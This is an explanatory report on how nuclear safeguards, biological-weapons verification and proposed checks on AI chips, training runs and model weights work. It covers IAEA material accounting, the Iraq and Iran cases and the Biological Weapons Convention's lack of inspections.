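# What Must Be Verified: Fissile Material, Dual-Use Biology, and AI Chips, Training Runs and Model Weights

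## What verification has to establish

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments developed most verification methods during and after the Cold War to support treaties on nuclear and, later, chemical weapons. Researchers are now asking whether similar methods could support limits on artificial intelligence (AI), and diplomats in Geneva are again discussing whether such methods could support the existing ban on biological weapons.

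Verification depends heavily on what inspectors would count. In a nuclear programme, they count uranium and plutonium. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, they do so because acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both metals are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A biological laboratory contains nothing as easy to track, since microbes multiply and the equipment serves vaccine makers as well as weapon makers. In AI, inspectors could count specialised processors, the computations that run on them, or the files that those computations produce. Unlike a processor, which is a physical object with a location, a file can be in many places at once.

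### Declarations, diversion and access

Most verification starts with a declaration, in which a party reports what it holds and where. Items it reports are declared, and anything it leaves out is undeclared. For declared items the main worry is diversion, which means moving an item from a permitted use to a forbidden or unknown one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats the removal of material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so its inspectors don't have to find a bomb, or a plan for one, if material has left peaceful use and nobody can account for it.

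A verifier can gather evidence with or without the help of the party it is checking. National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it can use to observe another country without permission, and sometimes they are enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) cites the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, which needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to hide a naval build-up. The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear arms also relied largely on satellite images, and on-site inspections came later. Nuclear safeguards combine both kinds of evidence. Intelligence agencies tip off the IAEA about suspect sites, and the IAEA can ask to visit places hidden from satellites.

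An inspector who enters a building may see things the agreement does not cover. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the inspected party and the inspectors agree on limits to the visit that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the IAEA's version, a state can ask for such limits to protect commercially sensitive information, meet safety requirements, or keep weapon-relevant knowledge from spreading. These limits must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the site holds nothing undeclared.

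None of this yields certainty, and the people who run verification systems have rarely claimed that it does. US Secretary of State George Shultz conceded that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" when he defended a missile treaty before the Senate in 1988. The IAEA similarly offers "credible assurances" and disclaims absolute ones. A system can still be worth having without certainty. Harack and colleagues write that verification detects violations, deters them by making detection likely, and gives compliant parties an official way to show that they are complying.

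### Two different jobs

People use "verification" for two different tasks. Panda and McKeon (2026) separate them in *Trust, but P(verify)* and complain that writers on AI tend to shift from one to the other.

One task, which falls to the IAEA, is to check that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. A state without nuclear weapons promises never to make them and accepts IAEA inspectors, but keeps its power reactors. The inspectors aim to detect in good time the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. A state breaches its obligations if it violates the safeguards or refuses them.

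The other task is to check that rival states keep the limits they have set for each other. Both sides may well possess the weapon, and the agreement caps its numbers, bans certain types or restricts testing. The parties negotiate a protocol for each case, and Panda and McKeon stress that no general form exists. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, came with very intrusive inspections. American inspectors spent years outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying containers big enough to hold a banned missile. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, has a monitoring network that works entirely at a distance. About 300 stations detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion, and analysts trace them to the source. The stations operate even though the treaty has never entered into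 force.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, uses the motto "trust but verify" for the US-Soviet treaties and "never trust, just verify" for inspectors of peaceful nuclear programmes.

The difference between safeguards and arms control matters for AI because there are proposals of both kinds. A rule that companies may train large systems only under certain conditions, with an international body confirming that each government enforces it, resembles IAEA safeguards. A mutual limit between the United States and China would be much more like arms control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores the possibilities for this sort of limit. Each side would be examining the other's most valuable computing, some of it military, and neither could start by assuming that the other's activities were civilian. A verification method that works well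 enough for the first proposal may therefore be unacceptable for the second.

Panda and McKeon warn that although the available technology has limited nuclear verification, the main obstacles have been political. That seems right about the nuclear record, but it doesn't mean technical limits are unimportant. Harack and colleagues point out that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification, partly because the great powers doubted that a hidden violation would seriously threaten them. How much verification states demand thus depends on how much a secret violation could hurt them. If AI turns out to be as strategically important as many governments expect, they are likely to demand a lot of verification, and technical weaknesses would then make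 agreement politically harder.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A state can prove it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but proving it has none takes much longer, because any building the inspectors have not visited could contain one. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. It affects everything an agreement might cover. For example, a party can fully account for one research team's work and still be unable to show that no second team exists.

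The IAEA describes the problem as one of correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is there and in the stated use, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and measuring, but completeness depends on what is at places that are not on the list.

The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. These failures led the IAEA to begin a programme in 1993 to test whether declarations were complete as well. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, the template for a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Until 1999, the agency had never concluded that *all* the nuclear material in a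 country, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities.

Even the IAEA, the oldest and best-equipped inspectorate of its kind, still finds it hard to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, although the material emits radiation. The agency reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, and 137 of the 182 also had an additional protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 states. For another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material. It did not suspect those 61 of hiding anything, but it lacked sufficient grounds to say they weren't.

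Inspectors have ways of narrowing the gap. They can anchor their work in declarations, which make concrete claims that someone can test, and look for inconsistencies between those claims and other evidence such as trade records or satellite images. They can also exploit scarcity. Suppose that a country has acquired 100,000 units of some essential input, and inspectors have accounted for 95,000 of them in permitted uses. Then whatever the country is doing in secret, it is doing with 5,000 units or fewer:

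*hidden stock ≤ total supply − stock accounted for*

The inequality is reliable only if the figure for total supply is accurate. A secret factory would invalidate it, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge for chips. It also assumes that the amount of the input doesn't grow unless someone adds to it, which is reasonable for plutonium but not for bacteria, because they reproduce.

### The bodies that exist today

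The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the verification that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Biological weapons have no such inspectorate. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provides no way to verify compliance, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its members on 7 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A working group has had verification back on its agenda since 2022, after a 21-year deadlock, but the text under negotiation in August concerned what future discussions of it might cover (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). AI has no international inspectorate either. The two nearest arrangements, one national and one diplomatic, do not send inspectors from one country into another's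 data centres. American AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), and in September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

### Chips, training runs and weights

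An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Software combines the weights with an input, such as a question, in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the file of weights and some modest software has, for practical purposes, the model.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. It starts with more or less arbitrary numbers as the weights. It then feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Developers usually follow the main run with fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that shapes the model's behaviour. Both count as training runs because both produce or change weights. Using the finished model to get outputs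 is called inference.

All of this takes compute, the computation a task uses. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Ordinary processors do this arithmetic slowly. AI chips are processors specialised to do many of these operations at once, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Their designers include Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China.

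These activities require very different amounts of money and hardware. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that creating one of the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who already had a large model's weights could make small changes to it and run it on a limited scale on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. Creating a large model is therefore easier to notice than small-scale modification or use. Inference has become somewhat more important to what a model can do since developers began to build "reasoning" models, which do more computation during use to give better answers.

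Training also needs data and algorithms, the methods that turn data into a model. Most verification proposals focus on compute because it is the only one of the three that is physical equipment. Data and algorithms are information, so a party would find it extremely difficult to show that it has not kept a copy.

### Six questions for every object

The same six questions apply to verifying fissile material, biological agents and equipment, AI chips, training runs, and model weights.

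1. Can it be counted? Counting requires a unit and some means of telling one item from the next. Kilograms serve for plutonium, and serial numbers might for chips. A training run is an event, so an inspector has to observe it as it happens or reconstruct it from what it leaves behind.

2. How much of it matters? Inspectors can overlook small discrepancies if small amounts are harmless. Where a trace is enough, or where the dangerous amount keeps falling as methods improve, they have much less room for error.

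3. Can it be copied or regrown? Nuclear accounting rests on a material balance, a comparison of what should be present with what inspectors measure. If a thief can take a sample and leave the original in place, the balance shows nothing missing.

4. How fast can it be turned to harm? The answer sets the pace of inspection. An annual visit is little use against a conversion that takes a week, and the IAEA accordingly ties the frequency of its routine inspections to how soon it needs to detect a diversion of the material in question.

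5. Does forbidden use look different from permitted use? Political scientists call this distinguishability. Where the difference lies mainly in what the user intends, an inspector can have full access to a site and still come away without an answer.

6. What else does an inspection reveal? This depends partly on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq, Harack and colleagues note, out of concern that they would expose the security apparatus that kept him in power. One reason the biological convention has no inspectors is that they would have had to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including its trade secrets. For digital objects there may be a way round the problem. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic techniques that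 let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, while the data stay hidden.

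## How fissile material is measured and how hidden stocks are found

The IAEA's methods for counting uranium and plutonium work very well for fuel rods at a reactor and much less well for plutonium dissolved in acid. They stop working when a government keeps inspectors out, as Iran has done at the sites Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

### Why uranium and plutonium suit accounting

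A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, allowing a chain reaction. In practice this means uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is an isotope, one of several versions of an element that differ in atomic weight, and it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. A state that wants a uranium bomb has to raise that share through enrichment, usually by spinning a uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and bomb designers prefer about 90%.

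Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons. The operator must then dissolve the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive, and extract the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing.

Both routes need large, specialised plants, so inspectors can concentrate on a few kinds of facility. A few other routes are possible in theory. Thorium in a reactor yields uranium-233, which the IAEA treats as strictly as plutonium. Reactor fuel also produces neptunium and americium as by-products. In 1999 the IAEA's board judged the risk from neptunium to be considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium to be practically nil, so the agency monitors both through voluntary arrangements.

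The stock also changes in predictable ways. Plutonium in a locked store only decreases, at a known rate. This decay can affect the accounts, since half of any stock of plutonium-241 decays in a little over 14 years. Reactors create plutonium and consume uranium, but engineers can calculate both amounts from how long the reactor has run and at what power.

Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at energies that identify the isotope, and plutonium also emits neutrons. An inspector with a portable detector can therefore distinguish a can of plutonium from a can of lead without opening either, but only at close range. The gamma rays from uranium-235 are weak enough for a thin layer of lead to absorb them, and no satellite can detect a store of highly enriched uranium by its radiation.

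Full accounting starts after mining, once uranium is pure enough to be made into reactor fuel or enriched. It ends when the IAEA agrees that the material is used up, too dilute to use, or practically irrecoverable.

### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it includes the material a bomb maker would lose in processing. The timeliness goal is how soon after a diversion the agency aims to detect it, and it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

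| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

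For enriched uranium, the threshold applies only to the mass of uranium-235, so reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% reaches a significant quantity at about 1,700 kg of uranium.

The conversion times assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They exclude the time needed for moving the material and for final assembly. Even so, the one-month goal looks too long for metal, which a prepared state could turn into bomb parts before the next monthly inspection. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* cites the agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The guideline allows longer intervals where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, presumably because such a state would have no secret plant in which to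 process diverted material.

The quantities have drawn more criticism than the deadlines. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called them outdated and technically wrong. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT (20 kilotons). They estimated that the same design with 3 kg would have yielded one kiloton, and that a highly skilled designer could get one kiloton from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. American designers had tested bombs with very small cores as early as 1951. Cochran and Paine wanted the quantities cut about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

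Cochran and Paine quote the IAEA's rationale that the thresholds concern a state's first bomb and allow for material lost in manufacturing. The agency said smaller bombs would need the sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states, which it set aside as special cases. Cochran and Paine answered that those techniques date from the late 1940s and early 1950s, that much of the relevant knowledge is now public, and that a bomb maker could recover much of the lost material. They added that a sensible threshold would be well below the amount in one bomb, since a state could take a little from each of several plants.

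Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the numbers have nevertheless stayed the same because they determine how often inspectors must visit. Lowering the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg, which the US Department of Energy uses, would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is chronically short of money. Moore doesn't defend 8 kg as the right amount, and accepts that a "hole" arguably exists if a bomb's worth of material can go undetected because it weighs less than that.

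The critics have the stronger argument on the physics. The first plutonium bomb exploded used less plutonium than the IAEA's 8 kg threshold, and its 1945 design is not unusually advanced by today's standards. But the threshold is partly a decision about inspection workload, and lowering it would change little by itself at the largest plants, because the measurement error there is already many times 8 kg.

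### What inspectors do at a plant

At a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides, verification begins before it opens, when the state sends the IAEA the plant's design, including the layout, the path the material will take and the operator's bookkeeping procedures. Inspectors walk through the building to check that it matches the design. They also list the essential equipment, so that later inspectors will notice if the operator has added something that changes what the plant can do. The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones for which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves.

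Once the plant is running, the operator keeps a ledger of its nuclear material, and the state reports the entries to the IAEA. Inspectors check the ledger against the material on site by counting the cans, rods and fuel assemblies and reading their identity numbers. This is a large part of the job at a power reactor, because fuel arrives and leaves in intact, numbered assemblies.

A can with the right number on it may still hold the wrong material, so inspectors also weigh items and assay them, or measure how much uranium or plutonium is inside. Gamma and neutron detectors do this through the wall of the can. For greater accuracy, inspectors send a small sample to a laboratory, where chemists dissolve it and measure its composition.

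Assaying everything would take too long, so inspectors choose items at random. Suppose that a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants a significant quantity has to empty four of them. The number of cans to test is then approximately

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))*

where *N* is the number of cans in the store, *d* the number a diverter would have to empty, and *β* the chance of missing all of those that the inspectors are willing to accept. An even chance of finding at least one empty can requires 64 tests, and a 90% chance requires 175. The IAEA does sometimes work with probabilities as low as the first of these: its example for fresh fuel combines item counting with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. A diverter who skims 20 g from every can would pass this kind of test, and only the more precise laboratory measurements could catch the theft.

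Inspectors can't stay in the store all year, so before leaving they attach seals and install cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container since the last visit, though it does not keep anyone out. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing unusual, the inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If inspectors lose it, they have to measure again.

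The IAEA has listed the ways an operator might cheat. The operator could falsify shipping records, which inspectors counter by comparing the sender's figures with the receiver's. It could replace missing fuel with dummies, which is one reason inspectors assay items as well as count them. It could borrow material from another plant during an inspection, which fails if inspectors visit both plants at once. It could tamper with the cameras or delay the inspectors at the gate. It could also take material in amounts too small to distinguish from measurement error, which is the hardest method to counter.

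### Closing the balance

At least once a year the operator stops or runs down the plant, measures everything in it, and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

*MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock*

If a plant began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds only 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

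All four terms must be measured. If an operator instead calculates the plutonium in the waste by subtracting the product from the input, the MUF will always be zero, even when plutonium is missing.

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and some leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Every scale and detector also has some error. The MUF can come out negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore have to decide whether a given MUF is larger than error alone would explain.

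An illustrative reprocessing plant shows how much this limits them. It handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an overall error of 1%, roughly the accuracy that international standards expect of such plants, so the standard deviation of the MUF, σ (sigma), is 80 kg. If nobody has taken anything, the MUF will fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

The inspectors first choose an alarm level. To keep false alarms down to 5%, they must set it at 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. Now suppose that someone removes a quantity *L*. The MUF will on average equal *L*, but it will still scatter by 80 kg either way. If *L* is exactly 132 kg, the alarm sounds only half the time. For the alarm to sound 95% of the time, *L* has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ:

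*L = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg*

That is about 3.3σ, or 33 significant quantities. The theft of one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. To detect the loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to cut its overall error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what it handles.

One remedy is to close the balance more often. A monthly balance covers about 667 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect in any one month falls to 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities, and they would learn of it within weeks. This makes a sudden theft much easier to detect.

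Monthly testing helps less against someone who takes a little every month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel. σ for the whole year is then about 23 kg, and a yearly loss of 76 kg is detectable. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up, and the detectable loss goes back to 263 kg. More tests also mean more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, twelve tests a year give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A running plant is also harder to measure than an empty one, so the monthly error may well be larger than 1%.

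Cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the doors force a thief to get the plutonium out of the building unnoticed as well as hide the loss in the books, though they don't make the accounting more accurate. The calculation for the 8,000 kg plant leaves them out, so it overstates how easy a real diversion would be. It is hard to say by how much, because no one can reliably estimate the probability of a camera being fooled. Cochran and Paine doubt that such measures would catch a carefully planned diversion by the plant's own operators, who know where every camera points.

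They also show how the error can build up from year to year. Their hypothetical fuel factory handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kg stays behind in sealed equipment. The operator can estimate this residue to within 10%. After five years the residue is 75 kg and the error is 7.5 kg, almost one significant quantity. If the threshold were 1 kg, the error would exceed it in the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out. At a real fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg of plutonium had accumulated in the equipment by 1994.

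Other plants have reported discrepancies of similar size. In 2005 the operator of Sellafield, a reprocessing site in England, listed 29.6 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for, or 3.7 significant quantities. British officials said that this was within the expected measurement error and that they had no evidence of a real loss. They were very likely right, but the balance would have looked just as normal if someone had taken part of the 29.6 kg. Cleaning out the equipment does not always explain a discrepancy. After one of more than 40 kg at an American plutonium plant in 1969, workers flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins but recovered less than a tenth of that amount.

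The operator of an enrichment plant can also misuse the equipment by bringing in undeclared uranium, enriching it and taking it away, and the records of declared material would still balance. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* warns that the owner of a large centrifuge plant may be tempted to use a small fraction of its capacity to make highly enriched uranium. The paper argues for forbidding commercial reprocessing, plutonium fuel fabrication and large-scale enrichment unless there are highly credible assurances against significant diversions. No international rule goes that far, and the IAEA accepts these plants and inspects them more intensively than reactors.

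### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

Everything described so far concerns material that a state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors had few ways to look for undeclared material, and Iraq took advantage of this.

Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspectors who regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights to search for nuclear activities. Inspectors then discovered a large enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared, parts of it at Tuwaitha. Iraqi engineers had been separating uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. They were also developing centrifuges.

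Iraq had also found a weakness in the timeliness goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, hoping to finish between two inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA could carry out some of its reforms under existing agreements, but others required states to grant it new legal powers. This second group became the Additional Protocol. A state with a protocol in force must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, which the ordinary accounting leaves out, and about its nuclear research and trade in specialised equipment. Under what the agency calls complementary access, inspectors can also visit places with no declared material to check for undeclared work or resolve an inconsistency. At a nuclear site, they can give as little as two hours' notice.

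These powers address the weakness that Iraq exposed. A secret enrichment plant has no declared stock for inspectors to check, but it needs ore, centrifuge parts and trained people, each of which may leave a trace in someone else's records. Exporting countries coordinate their controls on such goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose lists cover nuclear equipment and dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a bomb programme. The IAEA is not a member of the group, but it can compare what one state reports exporting with what another reports importing.

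Environmental sampling is the most sensitive of the newer tools. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth across a wall, pipe or ventilation duct and sends it to a laboratory, where analysts look for specks of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure the isotopes in individual specks with a mass spectrometer. Enrichment plants and laboratories constantly shed such dust, which is very hard to clean away completely. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5% and the cloth picks up specks enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

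Traces of nuclear material may have an innocent explanation. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, and the IAEA later accepted that most of it had probably arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. A speck of dust proves that a certain kind of material was once present on that surface or on something that touched it, but not how much there was or who made it.

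Sampling also requires access to the site. In 2020 Iran agreed to let inspectors into two places the IAEA had asked to visit. Crisis Group records that the inspectors took environmental samples at one and scheduled a visit to the other for later that month. But in June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing its many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations.

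The IAEA combines these kinds of evidence in acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. One path might start with the theft of declared spent fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. The analysts then plan inspections to detect at least one step on each path, and compare the state's reports with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research. They make no assumption about whether the state intends to follow any path.

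In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA compared this declaration with its laboratory analysis of samples from the site, which indicated several occasions and therefore probably more plutonium than North Korea had admitted. Inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites that might have settled the question, but North Korea refused. The agency could show that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it had left out.

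Where the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, with none undeclared, it may inspect some declared facilities less intensively. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because stolen spent fuel is of little use without a hidden plant to process it. But if the agency is wrong about hidden plants, it will also be watching the declared stock less closely than it should.

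### What the IAEA knows about Iran's uranium

When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA had a detailed account of Iran's enriched uranium. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the IAEA's board dated 4 June 2026, gives the agency's estimate for that day as 9,874.9 kg, most of it enriched to 5% or less. The most worrying part was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's reports and the plants' operating records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. No other state that has promised not to make nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to this level.

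The IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form, or where. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed facilities. In the months covered by the June report, they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they inspected again in September. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) still gives 440.9 kg as the stock Iran "maintains", but that figure is for the stock just before the bombing. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but as of the agency's newest report, on 13 November 2026, they had been unable to do so for 17 months.

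War damage only partly explains the IAEA's lack of access to Iran's nuclear facilities. Of the 22 declared facilities, the IAEA lists 13 as untouched by the June 2025 attacks. Three of these are reactor units at Bushehr, and the June report records no access to the other ten.

Satellites have filled very little of the gap. Before the attacks, Iran stored part of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance. The images can't show whether the vehicles are carrying uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal attack.

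Isfahan is also thought to have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, but the agency told its members in November that it did not know the exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material. Although Iran has formally declared the plant, inspectors know little more about it than they would if it were secret.

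Part of the problem predates the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been observing provisionally, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. It also stopped following a rule that requires states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The older version let states wait until about 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says that it therefore lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their parts, its heavy water and its uranium ore concentrate, and that this continuity cannot be restored. The number of centrifuges matters because it determines how quickly a hidden plant could enrich uranium from 60% to weapons grade.

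Even with full cooperation, inspectors who returned now would struggle to account for all the material. They would have to locate and measure whatever remains and compare it with the estimate for June 2025. If 30 kg were missing, the cause could be a damaged container, a collapsed tunnel or deliberate removal, and inspectors would have no seals or camera recordings to help them determine which. Those 30 kg would contain 18 kg of uranium-235, a little under three-quarters of a significant quantity. A gap of 42 kg, less than a tenth of the 60% stock, would contain a full significant quantity of 25 kg.

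In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Iran argues that attacks and threats of further attacks have made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. It has also told the agency that it worries about leaks, citing an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's fear of attack is reasonable after two bombing campaigns, but it does not make the uranium any less usable.

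### Material outside the system

Some of the most dangerous nuclear material is legally outside these checks. A state that has given up nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, mainly in submarine reactors. It must inform the IAEA, promise not to use the material for weapons while it is exempt, and agree to an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. Inspectors do not apply their usual checks to the fuel while it is in the submarine. This exemption matters because some naval reactors, including those in American and British submarines, run on weapons-grade fuel rather than low-enriched uranium.

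The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) do not have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA inspects some of the facilities that each state offers, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that nuclear material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". For India, Israel and Pakistan, its conclusion covered only the specific items under safeguards. Neither arrangement covers the stocks from which these countries make weapons.

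A treaty that capped those stocks would need an opening balance, which the United States has had trouble producing even for itself. Its accounts of military production leave about 2.4 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium unexplained. Officials attribute most of this to poor measurements, clerical errors and material left in pipes or thrown out as waste, which is plausible for plants built for speed. Still, 2.4 tonnes of plutonium is 300 significant quantities. The Soviet Union did not calculate MUF and relied on guarding its plants. Inspectors who tried to work out Russia's hidden stock by subtracting what they could see from what it once produced would start with a production figure that may be wrong by hundreds of bombs' worth.

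## Why biological agents and equipment resist counting

The gaps in the American and Russian plutonium accounts are large, but a tonne missing from the books in 1960 is at most a tonne today. A biological account has no such limit, because a few living cells left out of a declaration can later be grown into any quantity. Inspectors also learn less from finding dangerous microbes, because states may lawfully keep them for peaceful purposes.

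### A ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, after 22 states, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, had ratified it. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also renounce weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

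The treaty contains no list of forbidden microbes, so it covers an organism designed next year as fully as one known in 1972, but this also makes violations harder for inspectors to identify. The IAEA can treat nuclear material as diverted once it has left for unknown purposes. A freezer full of a dangerous bacterium, by contrast, is lawful if a vaccine project needs it and unlawful if the owner wants a weapon, and the bacteria are the same in both cases. Marie Chevrier, a political scientist quoted in *Annotation to Germ Gambits* (Smithson, 2011), says that for nearly any agent, a range of quantities would suit either a peaceful or a hostile purpose, and that within that range "a judgment of the intent of the possessor is inescapable".

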